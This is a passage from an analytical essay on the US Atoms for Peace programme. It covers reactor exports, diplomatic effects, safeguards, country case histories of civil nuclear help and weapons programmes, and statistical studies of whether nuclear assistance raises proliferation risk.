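Recipients also had to look after the used fuel. Visualizing Energy's *Where are the world’s nuclear research reactors?* reports that this is hardest for countries with a research reactor but little or no nuclear power, because they often lack the facilities and money for it. For a country that hardly used its reactor, the used fuel could be the most lasting result of the gift.

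### Exports for American companies

American companies built 23 of the 26 grant reactors. Ten came from American Machine & Foundry, whose president had been one of Washington's atomic negotiators. General Atomic developed a small research reactor called TRIGA, which spread to 23 countries within about two decades, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 2004 the IAEA still expected two or three of the next 16 or so research reactors to be TRIGAs.

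Power reactors brought in far more money. GAO found no precise figures for exports of nuclear plants, but the Commerce Department put them at about $1 billion a year in 1974. Enrichment services and nuclear materials earned the United States about another $400 million that year. Most American-designed power reactors ran on enriched uranium, so a customer who bought one would also need that fuel for decades. For years the United States was almost the only supplier outside the Soviet bloc.

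The American government financed much of this trade. Between 1958 and 1974 the Export-Import Bank, which lends money to foreign buyers of American goods, approved $2.1 billion in loans for 42 nuclear power projects. It also guaranteed about $736 million in private finance. Buyers had to repay this money with interest, but some of the orders might not have come without it.

The small grants of the 1950s explain little of a trade this large. Utilities in Europe and Japan bought reactors because they expected to need the power, and demand jumped after the oil shock of 1973. The research reactors may have helped American firms by teaching foreign engineers to work with American equipment and fuel. Any advantage faded as French and West German companies learned to build American-type reactors under licence. By the mid-1970s they were winning orders in Iran and Brazil that American companies had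 wanted.

The supplier also had to pay for a clean-up later. The United States had sent more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to 30 countries under programmes associated with Atoms for Peace, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 1978 it began developing safer fuel so that foreign research reactors could stop using this uranium, and from 1996 it took back used fuel. By 2004 it had received more than 5,500 fuel elements, the IAEA reports.

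### Influence and oil

In 1957 American officials thought the programme had already brought large diplomatic benefits. They believed that publicity for the peaceful atom had made American weapons tests more acceptable abroad, but conceded that they could not measure this. They also cited a poll in which 75 per cent of respondents in eleven countries said the United States led the world in peaceful nuclear development. A nuclear trade publication had conducted the poll, and many of its 102 respondents were nuclear specialists and industrialists. It shows that the programme had a good reputation in the industry, but not that it gave the United States influence over governments.

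Fuhrmann sees nuclear assistance as a way for suppliers to gain influence. He traces this motive through assistance to India, Iran and Libya, and covers oil in a separate chapter, *Oil for Peaceful Nuclear Assistance?*. The history of these countries suggests that a supplier could often get the terms it wanted in a deal but rarely got its way on much else.

Washington gave India more than $93 million in nuclear loans and grants between 1954 and 1974, according to Lavoy, partly to keep it from moving closer to the communist bloc. India stayed outside the bloc, as it had already intended. It also fought international inspections and signed a friendship treaty with Moscow in 1971. American influence was strongest when India wanted something specific. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, asked for a power reactor without the usual safeguards, which he called onerous. Washington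 refused, and India later accepted inspections at Tarapur to get the plant.

Iran received an American research reactor in the 1960s and wanted power reactors in the 1970s, when high oil prices had made it rich. American companies hoped for large orders, but West German and French firms signed contracts first. The United States and Iran were still negotiating an agreement to allow American sales when the 1979 revolution replaced a friendly government with a hostile one. The research reactor gave Washington no influence over the new government.

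The Soviet Union supplied Libya with a research reactor at Tajoura. Libya ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, as Moscow wished, and remained a good customer for Soviet weapons, but it also secretly sought help elsewhere to build a bomb. The arms trade was much larger than the nuclear trade, so the reactor deserves little credit for the friendship between the two countries.

It is harder to judge whether sharing nuclear technology helped suppliers get oil, because the countries involved had many other dealings. France sold Iraq a large research reactor in the mid-1970s, when France was buying a lot of Iraqi oil. But Iraq also wanted French weapons and industrial goods, and it needed customers for its oil anyway. The reactor may have helped French companies keep a privileged position, but it could not guarantee supplies, and Iraqi exports collapsed when the war with Iran began in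 1980.

### Safeguards pledges and treaty membership

The strongest argument that sharing benefited the supplier, and everyone else, is that countries accepted inspections in return for nuclear help. By September 1960, according to Lay, American safeguards covered more than 20,000 kilograms of uranium fuel and 365 tons of heavy water abroad. That month eight countries said they were willing to discuss handing the inspections over to the IAEA. The United States offered to put four of its own reactors under the agency's inspection, to show that a country could accept inspectors without losing its sovereignty.

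These early safeguards were a limited gain. An American agreement covered only what the United States had supplied, so its inspections mostly dealt with a risk that the sharing had created. The first system proposed for the IAEA was also narrow, applying to reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat and leaving out reprocessing plants.

Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a supplier more assurance than safeguards on its exports alone, because the treaty's safeguards cover all the nuclear material of a member without weapons, including any it makes itself. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, argues that suppliers used nuclear help to bring countries into the treaty. After India's test in 1974, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements. From case studies of how governments decided whether to join, Gibbons concludes that offering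 nuclear technology was an effective way to persuade them. A member government that later wanted a bomb would have to break the treaty or leave it publicly, and so would face heavier consequences than if it had never joined.

A pledge not to build a bomb can matter even if the government making it has no plans for one, because governments and their plans change, and the pledge also binds later governments that are more ambitious. This is a reply to the obvious objection that the countries easiest to persuade were those with no plans for a bomb, which gave up little by pledging and whose pledges may add little to anyone's security. Gibbons's case studies are also more useful here than a count of members, because they cover governments' reasons for joining.

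Most of this evidence concerns conditions that suppliers set in the 1970s and later. It supports trading technology for pledges, but gives less support to the United States' decision in the 1950s to provide help before the inspection system existed. Lavoy argues that the early programme produced the IAEA, the practice of safeguards and the expectation that countries should not acquire nuclear weapons, and that the 1968 treaty grew out of these.

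### What would have happened without the programme

None of these benefits can be credited wholly to Atoms for Peace, because the United States would not have remained the only supplier for long. The Soviet Union opened a small nuclear power station in June 1954, before the United States had one. Canada supplied the research reactor that India built near Bombay. Lay reported in 1959 that British firms had contracted to sell large reactors to Italy and Japan within the past year. Roitto (2020) describes how a growing number of other organisations and networks challenged the tight control that Britain and the United States initially held. If the United States had refused to help, a determined government could probably have found a reactor elsewhere.

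If other suppliers would have stepped in, the United States deserves less blame for spreading the technology, but also less credit for the isotopes, laboratories and power stations. It can still fairly claim that help came sooner and with more conditions attached.

Mustafa, by contrast, holds that the American initiative prompted the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada to start their own programmes of cooperation and training. If so, American restraint might have delayed all of them. Some evidence supports this in the Soviet case. American officials reported in 1957 that Moscow had at first opposed the idea of an international agency and then followed Washington's lead. But Britain and Canada had their own industries to promote and would probably have exported reactors anyway.

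People therefore draw very different conclusions from the same totals. The Energy for Growth Hub's *Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports* (2026), a memo in favour of nuclear exports, stresses that more than 30 countries have commercial nuclear power and only nine have nuclear weapons. But some of the nine also have nuclear power stations, and counting countries doesn't show who helped them or whether they needed the help. At the other extreme, Jacob Darwin Hamblin's history *The Wretched Atom*, as quoted in an E-International Relations review, argues that the promise of civilian atomic energy was "a formidable tool of state power" that exploited hopes and fears in the developing world.

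Hamblin's reading fits the electricity record best. Governments heard about cheap power for all, and many received a small reactor that got little use. His reading fits medicine less well, since nuclear scans, which research reactors make possible, became routine. The favourable reading is strongest for countries such as South Korea, which knew what they wanted from the technology and paid most of the cost themselves, but those countries were also the most able to buy it from another supplier.

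## What country histories show about civil help and weapons programmes

In May 1974 India set off an underground nuclear explosion with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. This is the clearest case of civil nuclear help leading to a bomb. Pakistan instead relied on stolen technology, Israel on secret French help, and South Africa on an enrichment process it developed largely at home. Japan sent more people to the American government's reactor schools than any other country and has never built a weapon.

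### How knowledge and materials spread

Some of the sharing began before Eisenhower's speech. The historian John Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* describes how the United States sent isotopes to friendly countries in the late 1940s for research and medicine. Between 1948 and 1954, about 40 foreign students learned to handle isotopes at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one of the sites of the wartime atomic bomb project.

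At the 1955 Geneva conference, the French explained how to extract plutonium. The conference drew 1,428 delegates from 73 countries, who exchanged more than 1,000 papers, according to GAO's *Difficulties in Determining If Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation* (1979). Much of the content had previously been secret. Between 1954 and 1968 the United States also gave 87 libraries of unclassified documents, each with about 60,000 items, to 62 countries and five international organisations. In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission held a symposium on reprocessing.

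American officials played down the risk because they thought a government without bomb material could do little with the knowledge. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked a few physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. According to the preface to the secret report on the exercise, almost all the necessary information was public. Officials relied on safeguards to keep bomb material out of reach.

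The US government saw little danger in training foreigners. The reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, taught 413 foreigners from 44 countries between 1955 and 1960. A more advanced institute replaced it and took another 256 before closing in 1965. A year-long course at Oak Ridge trained 115 more. The teaching focused on reactors but included some material on reprocessing and enrichment. Argonne encouraged each country to send a small group whose members would specialise in different areas and together take home an understanding of the whole field. The government ended these courses because universities had begun to offer similar ones and it did not want to compete with them for students.

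Between 1955 and early 1977, about 13,500 foreigners from outside the Soviet bloc did research at the US government's nuclear laboratories. At the three laboratories GAO examined closely, only a few dozen worked on reprocessing or enrichment. But about a tenth of the 1,665 foreign researchers at Oak Ridge worked on other unclassified projects, such as reactor metallurgy, that could have helped a weapons programme indirectly.

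Universities were even more open. In autumn 1977, 35 per cent of doctoral students in nuclear engineering in the United States were foreign. The government checked them no more closely than it checked foreign arts students, and it did not count how many came from each country.

The IAEA also awarded 65 fellowships for the study of reprocessing between 1958 and 1976, 38 of them in 1975, the year after India's test. India and Argentina, which had both stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, received the most. The agency did not formally decide until 1977 to refuse training in sensitive subjects unless the applicant's government accepted safeguards on the plants that would benefit.

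People who run a reactor learn skills that papers and lectures cannot teach, such as handling radioactive fuel, measuring neutrons and working behind shielding. This experience matters more to a newcomer than to an established nuclear power. Only 75 of the 1,153 specialists working on weapons at the two American design laboratories had a background in nuclear engineering, nuclear chemistry or nuclear physics. Most of the rest were general physicists, engineers and chemists. But the United States had been making bomb material for decades, and a country that had never made any would need people who understood reactors and fuel.

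Suppliers also shipped material that could be used directly in a weapon. The United States, for example, exported tons of highly enriched uranium for research reactors. About 25 kilograms is enough for a bomb, according to GAO's *Obstacles to U.S. Ability to Control and Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad*.

Most of these exports went to countries that nobody suspected, but at least one government planned to turn reactor fuel into a weapon. Matthew Bunn's survey of about 15 countries, *Civilian Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons Programs* (2001), recounts that after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to build a bomb from the highly enriched uranium at its research reactor, which was under IAEA safeguards. The Gulf War ended the attempt.

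GAO concluded that nobody could accurately estimate how much American training had contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. There was no suitable data or method for analysing it, and nobody could be sure what the trainees or their governments intended. The history of a single country is more useful, because a historian can at least find out where the bomb material came from.

### India

The Indian case began in 1956, when Canada agreed to give India a large research reactor under the Colombo Plan, a scheme of mostly Commonwealth aid to Asia. According to a summary of the agreement, *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid the external costs of designing, making and installing the reactor and trained the staff. India provided the site and local labour, and promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The United States sold India heavy water for the reactor, which became known as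 CIRUS, for Canada, India and the United States.

The agreement did not require international safeguards, because none existed yet. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes the controls as minimal and says they left India wide scope to make plutonium for explosives. The reactor ran from 1960 to 2010.

India built a plant to separate the plutonium, using a chemical process that the United States had declassified under Atoms for Peace. An American firm helped to design the plant, and India sent 73 people to the schools at Argonne and Oak Ridge. Civil help therefore supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, the heavy water, the separation method and some of the training. India's own scientists designed the explosive device and ran the programme. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that after the 1974 test the reactor went on to make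 much of the plutonium for India's weapons.

Several people saw early that civil nuclear help could lead to weapons. In September 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee, told the State Department that without effective international controls even India would "go into the weapons business" once it could make plutonium. In January 1955 India's Homi Bhabha had asked an American diplomat for technical information on the effects of nuclear explosions. The United States refused, but according to Lavoy's article for the Arms Control Association, American officials never suspected that Bhabha was trying to make weapons.

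The promise of peaceful use failed partly because the two sides interpreted it differently. India argued that a nuclear explosion could be peaceful. This idea was respectable at the time, and from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s at least 18 American civilian colleges offered courses on using nuclear explosions for purposes such as digging canals and harbours. In November 1970 the United States formally told India that using plutonium from CIRUS to make such explosives would break the heavy-water agreement. India replied that it did not intend to develop weapons but could use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, according to declassified papers reported by Firstpost.

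On the day of India's 1974 nuclear test, the State Department reviewed what India had said over the years. Its cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), notes that Indian officials had spoken only of studies and never said what they would do, and concludes, "We find no dissimulation here." Before the test, India had disputed what its promise meant, and neither supplier had forced a resolution.

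The suppliers also misjudged India's plans and their own ability to detect a diversion. In 1972 Canada's nuclear regulator thought India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap or processing waste. But its chairman had just returned from India convinced there was "no chance" of a test while Indira Gandhi and her atomic energy chief were in office, according to US Embassy Canada's *India's Nuclear Intentions* (1972). The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) reports that an official review after the test criticised American intelligence for "waffling judgments" and failing to follow up leads.

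The Canadian reactor, CIRUS, probably brought India's test forward by years, and perhaps by a decade, but nobody can show that India would have gone without the bomb if it had not received the reactor. India started its next large plutonium-producing research reactor, Dhruva, in 1985, 25 years after CIRUS. That gap overstates the time saved, because India was in no hurry to build another reactor when it already had CIRUS. Bhabha also had other possible suppliers, and might have obtained a similar reactor from one of them a few years later.

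The test prompted the United States to set up a group of supplier countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. It also drew attention to critics whom few people had listened to before. In the 1960s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and the historian Roberta Wohlstetter had called the usual separation of the civil from the military atom "a distinction without much difference". *Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules*, a 1976 essay in Wohlstetter's collected writings, attacked the idea that the right to peaceful nuclear energy includes reprocessing. A passage quoted by Lewis (2009) on the blog Arms Control Wonk mocks this as a natural right to "Life, Liberty, and the Pursuit of Plutonium".

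The criticism fits India well, because India separated its plutonium in a programme it called peaceful and claimed to have kept every promise. It is less useful for countries that made their bomb material by enriching uranium in plants that no supplier had agreed to provide.

### Pakistan and South Africa

The United States supplied Pakistan with a small research reactor, which began operating under safeguards in 1965. Pakistan also sent about 35 people to the three American courses. One Argonne trainee, Munir Ahmad Khan, became chairman of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission in 1972 and led its effort to make a bomb from plutonium.

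Pakistan wanted a reprocessing plant for its weapons programme, and France agreed to supply one, ostensibly for civil use. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, the prime minister at the time, later wrote that the plant was "all we needed" for a full nuclear capability. The deal collapsed under American pressure in the late 1970s. Bunn reports that senior Pakistani officials later told American experts they had meant to train staff at the French plant and make the bomb material elsewhere. If so, inspectors could have accounted for every gram of material at the French plant without preventing the bomb.

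Pakistan's first weapons used highly enriched uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a civil enrichment company owned by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took Urenco's technology for enriching uranium in centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders, back to Pakistan. China also helped secretly, possibly by supplying a weapon design.

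Pakistan's centrifuge technology leaked through poor security at a civil company; nobody had chosen to share it. Hymans (2011) argues in a footnote to *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* that Khan's spying would have ended almost as soon as it began if his employers had followed the basic precautions already in their rules. American help gave Pakistan trained people, including the man who ran the plutonium effort, but not the material for the first bombs.

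South Africa received an American research reactor, SAFARI-1, which started in 1965, and sent 16 people to the American schools. It made its bomb material with its own enrichment process, which was related to a West German method. It also secretly bought foreign equipment and had substantial help from Germany. The government announced the enrichment plant and said it was for the civil nuclear programme. South Africa later built six weapons and dismantled them around 1990.

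Bunn thinks foreign assistance mattered to South Africa mainly because it created a base of skilled people while the programme was still civil. One of the South Africans trained at Argonne later ran the corporation that enriched the uranium. This career gives Bunn's view some support, but South Africa had good universities and a uranium-mining industry, and would probably have found a capable manager without Argonne.

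By 1976 some American institutions had become more careful. The South African enrichment corporation asked to have one of its scientists trained in enriching uranium with lasers, a method well suited to making weapons-grade material. Los Alamos refused because it did its laser enrichment work in a secure area. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) refused after informal talks with officials in Washington, and the University of California at Berkeley refused without consulting the responsible government department. The universities' research was unclassified, so either could legally have accepted him without telling anyone.

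### Israel and Iran

France gave Israel its main help by supplying the reactor and plutonium plant at Dimona, in the Negev desert. Both were ostensibly civil, and France required no safeguards. Norway sold Israel the heavy water in return for a promise of peaceful use, which Israel later broke. American officials visited Dimona in the 1960s to confirm that the work was peaceful, but Israel hid the weapons programme from them. In 1968 Israel apparently took 200 tons of uranium off a Belgian ship at sea after a front company had bought the cargo.

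The American research reactor at Nahal Sorek played little or no part in Israel's weapons programme. It was much less powerful than Dimona and was under inspection. Eighteen Israelis attended the American schools, and some may later have worked at Dimona. Lavoy lists Israel with India and Pakistan as countries that diverted American nuclear assistance to military uses, but Bunn mentions no confirmed American contribution to the Israeli weapon. Bunn's account is more convincing, because France and Norway supplied everything the plutonium route required except the uranium.

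The United States helped Israel indirectly. Its offer of a reactor and training made nuclear research a normal activity for a friendly government, which made Dimona easier to explain away.

Iran's case is harder to judge because the 1979 revolution removed the government that had received most of the American help. The American research reactor in Tehran started in 1967, and Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. In the mid-1970s Iran paid MIT to train 50 students in nuclear engineering. In 1977, 48 of the 145 foreign graduate students in nuclear engineering at three universities GAO visited were Iranian.

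Oak Ridge began a two-year course for staff from Iran's nuclear centre at Esfahan in mid-1978. The Department of Energy had wanted to charge about $162,000 more than first quoted. The State Department persuaded it not to, because American firms hoped to sell Iran six to eight power reactors. Iran stopped paying in early 1979, and the course ended.

Bunn dates the origins of Iran's weapons programme to the Shah's time. He says the civil programme helped it by training people and giving Iran a reason to shop for equipment abroad. Some of those trained in America later held senior posts, including Ali Akbar Salehi, who took a doctorate in nuclear engineering at MIT in 1977 and headed Iran's atomic energy organisation for about ten years in total. But many of the trained Iranians left after the revolution or never returned home, and the centrifuges came from the smuggling network that A. Q. Khan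 ran from Pakistan.

The Tehran reactor gave Iran a justification for enriching uranium to a higher level. The United States stopped supplying fuel after the revolution, and Argentina later converted the reactor to run on uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent. In 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to that level itself, saying it needed fuel for the reactor. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work required to reach weapons grade.

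The IAEA concluded that Iran ran a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021, and by June 2025 the IAEA estimated that it had more than 400 kilograms at that level. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants that month. A small reactor from 1967 was still affecting the dispute more than forty years later, although it had never made a useful amount of plutonium.

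### Japan and Sweden

In 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. Of those eight, which Robichaud lists in Asterisk, China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually acquired them, while Japan, West Germany, Sweden and Australia did not.

Japan received as much civil nuclear help as any country. It bought American research and power reactors and sent 121 people to the American schools. It later built its own enrichment and reprocessing plants, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows. It owns roughly 45 tons of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France, and could probably make a weapon quickly if it decided to.

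The numbers trained at the American schools have little to do with who built a bomb:

| Country | People trained at Argonne and Oak Ridge, 1955–65 | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 121 | No weapon |
| India | 73 | Tested in 1974 and 1998 |
| Italy | 55 | No weapon |
| Spain | 42 | No weapon |
| West Germany | 41 | No weapon |
| Brazil | 40 | Secret programme, later cancelled |
| Pakistan | About 35 | Tested in 1998 |
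| Israel | 18 | Had weapons by about 1967 |
| South Africa | 16 | Built six weapons, then dismantled them |
| Iran | 11 | Secret weapons effort, no known weapon by mid-2025 |

The comparison is rough. It leaves out people who studied at universities or worked in laboratories, which is why Iran's figure looks so small, and it doesn't show what each person learned. Even so, it is hard to argue from these figures that training by itself made a country want a bomb. Most of the trainees came from countries with large industries or ambitious power programmes.

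Robichaud argues that countries like Japan weighed the benefits and drawbacks of a bomb and decided against it. The United States protected its allies, often on the condition that they stay non-nuclear. Treaty membership and the threat of sanctions discouraged countries from building a bomb. The Japanese public also remembered Hiroshima and Nagasaki. None of these reasons concerns technical ability, so withholding reactors from Japan would have left it with less electricity without making it much less likely to build a weapon.

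American help probably made a Swedish bomb less likely. Sweden's nuclear programme of the 1950s combined power with weapons research and relied on heavy-water reactors, which could also make plutonium. The United States then offered a different type of power reactor, with enriched fuel, under safeguards. Swedish industry, already frustrated by delays, dropped the heavy-water design, Bunn recounts. Without industry's support, the government could no longer justify the heavy-water reactors as a civil project. By the mid-1960s the weapons programme had ended for lack of political support at home. Sweden was a democracy that debated the bomb openly, so an attractive civil alternative could change the outcome, but the same offer would have mattered less to a government working in secret.

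### Yugoslavia and the departing scientists

Hymans argues that the emigration of scientists is only one of the ways civil cooperation can weaken a weapons programme. Research on technology transfer suggests that recipients can gain less than suppliers give, contrary to what most writers assume. Recipients often lack the organisation to use what they are given, and suppliers often do not pass on the practical know-how that comes with experience.

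Hymans also argues that foreign training and contacts can make a weapons programme's scientists harder to keep. The argument draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote that members of a failing organisation can stay loyal, complain ("voice") or leave ("exit"). Scientists with foreign ties have more to lose by staying loyal, because secret weapons work brings no publications and may damage their international reputations. They can complain more safely, since foreign colleagues may protest if the government retaliates, and leave more easily, since foreign laboratories already know their work. A poorly managed programme in a small country may then lose the few people it cannot replace.

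Yugoslavia is a hard test of this idea because it received so much help. The Soviet Union built a heavy-water research reactor at Vinča, near Belgrade, and transferred ownership of the fuel without conditions. The United States supplied a reactor in Slovenia and an equipment grant for a laboratory that could extract plutonium from used fuel on an experimental scale. Norway trained Yugoslav staff in reprocessing from 1962, and in 1966 the scientists at Vinča extracted their first small quantities of plutonium. On paper, the country then had most of what it needed for a weapons programme.

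In 1974, weeks after India's nuclear test, President Josip Broz Tito of Yugoslavia called a meeting of his military and scientific leaders and ordered them to build a bomb. Ivo Slaus, a physicist at the meeting, thought the order was either megalomaniac or a bluff. Less than a month later he left for a research post in Washington that he had already arranged. The project had made essentially no progress when Tito died in 1980, and it ended in 1987.

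By 1974 Yugoslavia had lost the people who might have built a nuclear bomb. In the 1950s it sent 440 scientists abroad for specialised training, and although most returned, many of the most talented did not. By 1961 six of the seven men who had led the country's three nuclear institutes had resigned, and four had emigrated. In 1968 French visitors reported that a fifth of the scientific staff at Vinča were working abroad.

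Others stayed and resisted. Ivan Supek, who had founded the institute in Zagreb, opposed the purchase of the Soviet reactors and used his international fame to make himself hard to dismiss. Dragoslav Popović, who had worked in Norway, became the IAEA's director of safeguards in 1961 and helped bring Yugoslavia under an inspection agreement.

Hymans blames the failure of the Yugoslav bomb programme mainly on poor organisation and management, and does not claim that foreign contacts alone stopped it. An order from the top in 1961, apparently from Tito, also held the programme back by halting plans for a reactor to make bomb-grade plutonium. The government halved the nuclear budget in 1966, about the time it opened the borders to emigration, and scientists then left in large numbers. Many would have gone even without Atoms for Peace, although foreign contacts helped them find scientific work.

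The same cooperation also left nuclear material at risk of theft. Bunn wrote in 2001 that Vinča still held nearly 50 kilograms of unused Soviet fuel enriched to 80 per cent, enough for a weapon, and employed many scientists from the former programme. The loss of scientists made a Yugoslav bomb less likely but did not protect the fuel from theft. Russia took the fuel back in 2002.

It is unclear how many countries resembled Yugoslavia. Hymans expects the effect in small developing countries with badly run programmes and regards India as an exception. India ran its programme well and had so many scientists that it could lose some and still benefit from those who returned or helped from abroad. Pakistan fits the theory less easily, because A. Q. Khan left for Europe, as the theory would predict, but returned with centrifuge designs. Hymans also suggests that training in the Soviet Union may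 have caused less emigration, which matters because many countries took help from both sides.

### Whether the bombs would have come anyway

Critics and defenders of Atoms for Peace disagree mostly about what would have happened without it. Henry Sokolski, a critic whom Hymans quotes, accepts that nuclear weapons would still have spread, but says the spread would have been "far more limited" and would have come much later. American officials told GAO that the United States was more likely to prevent the spread of weapons by taking part than by staying out, since countries could get the technology without American help.

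A single country's history cannot show how often civil help reaches a weapons programme. The histories together cannot show this either, because historians write mostly about governments that tried to build a bomb. Comparing all recipients is a better way to find out, and Fuhrmann, who did this, found that civil help made the spread of weapons more likely on average.

Lavoy points to Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea, where controls that began under Atoms for Peace exposed or stopped the diversion of civil technology. The programme deserves credit for this, but civil help had also contributed to the problem. In Brazil, for example, the military ran a secret programme alongside a safeguarded one with West Germany. It moved people trained in the safeguarded programme into the secret one, and is believed to have used technology from the safeguarded programme too.

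Bunn's wider survey supports a middle position. Most governments that wanted a bomb made the material in special military plants rather than diverting it from civil ones, and they sought weapons mainly because of security fears, prestige and domestic politics. But the civil nuclear industry was a major source of the technology in those plants and gave governments an excuse to buy it. It also trained people, some of whom then argued for a bomb. The political scientist James Walsh told Bunn that the biggest effect of Atoms for Peace may have been to spread "little Atomic Energy Commissions, many of which became bomb advocates". In an early example, France's civil atomic agency provided both the experts and some of the leading supporters of its weapon, although the French programme owed little to American aid.

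Even if foreign help only saved time, the time could matter, because some countries gave up their programmes before they had a weapon. Civilian governments in Argentina and Brazil ended the secret programmes they had inherited from military rulers, and Sweden abandoned its plans. If help had brought any of these countries to a bomb ten years sooner, the later government would have had to dismantle an arsenal, as South Africa did, instead of cancelling a project.

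## What statistical comparisons across countries show

Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000. Political scientists studying whether civil nuclear help makes a bomb more likely have only those nine cases, plus the governments that tried and then stopped or failed. They cannot assign nuclear help at random, so they compare countries that received it with countries that did not, and try to account for other differences between them.

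Statistical comparisons usually treat each country in each year as a separate observation, so Pakistan in 1971 is one and Pakistan in 1972 is another. For each observation, researchers record what nuclear help the country had received, whether it started a weapons programme or acquired a bomb, and other facts, called controls, such as its wealth, industry, allies and rivals. They then use a statistical model to estimate how much the yearly risk of starting a programme or acquiring a bomb differs between countries that received help and countries that did not but had similar controls.

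### Four ways of measuring help

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) reached the most worrying conclusion, that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb. The study used more than 2,000 bilateral agreements from 1950 to 2000, which Fuhrmann also used to study suppliers' motives. The link was stronger for countries that also faced threats to their security. Fuhrmann argues that help lowers the expected cost of a weapons programme. That saving may tempt a government that has just lost a war, as Pakistan had in 1971, more than one with no dangerous enemies.

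Fuhrmann argues that even seemingly innocuous help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raises the risk of proliferation. He concludes that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof" and urges the main suppliers, including the United States, to reconsider how willingly they give it.

Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) looked mainly at sensitive nuclear help. He counted a country as a recipient once another state had helped it design or build a weapon, given it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it with an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. He required at least two sources for each case and found twelve recipients, from China in 1958 to Libya and North Korea in 1997. He then used data on 156 countries up to 2000 to estimate the yearly risk that a country would acquire the bomb.

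Sensitive help was associated with a 711 per cent increase in that risk, with controls for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, political system and trade. Kroenig thinks such help gives the recipient designs that are known to work, saves it money and can let it learn from experienced people. Chinese technicians, for example, stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they had helped with was running. He thinks the help may also put a bomb within the recipient's reach before other countries can organise pressure. He concludes that a country's ability to make the bomb explains more than its desire for one.

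Kroenig also tested ordinary reactors and reported the result in a footnote. Countries that had received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire a bomb, which is close to the opposite of Fuhrmann's finding about reactors. In some versions of the model this difference was statistically significant, meaning that a gap so large would rarely arise by chance. Kroenig suggests that the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty may be working.

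Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, responded to Fuhrmann in the journal that had published his article, and Fuhrmann took part in the exchange. Judging by their 2009 articles, Kroenig and Fuhrmann disagree about whether ordinary civilian nuclear help is dangerous on its own. The Indian case favours Fuhrmann, because the plutonium came from a research reactor.

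Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found that countries receiving IAEA technical aid on the fuel cycle, the chain of steps from uranium ore to used fuel, were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Governments have to ask the agency for such projects, so the result could partly reflect which governments were already interested in the technology.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller tested whether countries with nuclear energy programmes were more likely to start weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000. He counted a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor in operation or under construction. After controlling for wealth and industry, he found no significant difference. Among countries that did seek a bomb, those with an energy programme were not significantly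 more likely to get one.

| Study | Help measured | Outcome measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Bilateral civil nuclear agreements of all kinds | Starting a weapons programme; acquiring the bomb | Higher risk, especially under security threats |
| Kroenig | Enrichment, reprocessing, weapons-grade material or weapon design | Acquiring the bomb | Risk about eight times as high |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical aid on the fuel cycle | Seeking or acquiring the bomb | Higher risk |
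| Miller | Power reactors operating or under construction | Starting a weapons programme; acquiring the bomb once a programme exists | No significant difference after controls |

Part of the disagreement comes from these definitions. Miller lists 24 countries that signed an agreement related to nuclear power but did not begin building a power reactor. Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria are among them, and all five appear in his data as having sought weapons. Fuhrmann counts these countries as having received help, while Miller counts them as having no energy programme. If an agreement came before the weapons effort, the same country is evidence in Fuhrmann's study that help is dangerous, and evidence in Miller's that weapons programmes arise without power reactors.

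Miller also left out research reactors, the programme's most typical gift, which limits what we can conclude about Atoms for Peace from his result. He did this partly because the current policy debate concerns power stations, and partly because many countries with a research reactor never went further. He adds that testing nuclear know-how in general would be "close to tautological", since nobody can build a bomb without some of it. This slightly overstates the point, because a country can develop the knowledge at home, as several did, so whether foreign help makes a bomb more likely is still a real question.

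### What a large ratio means when bombs are rare

Percentages like Kroenig's 711 are easy to misread because they describe a change in a risk that starts out very small. Miller's figures are the simplest to convert into numbers of countries.

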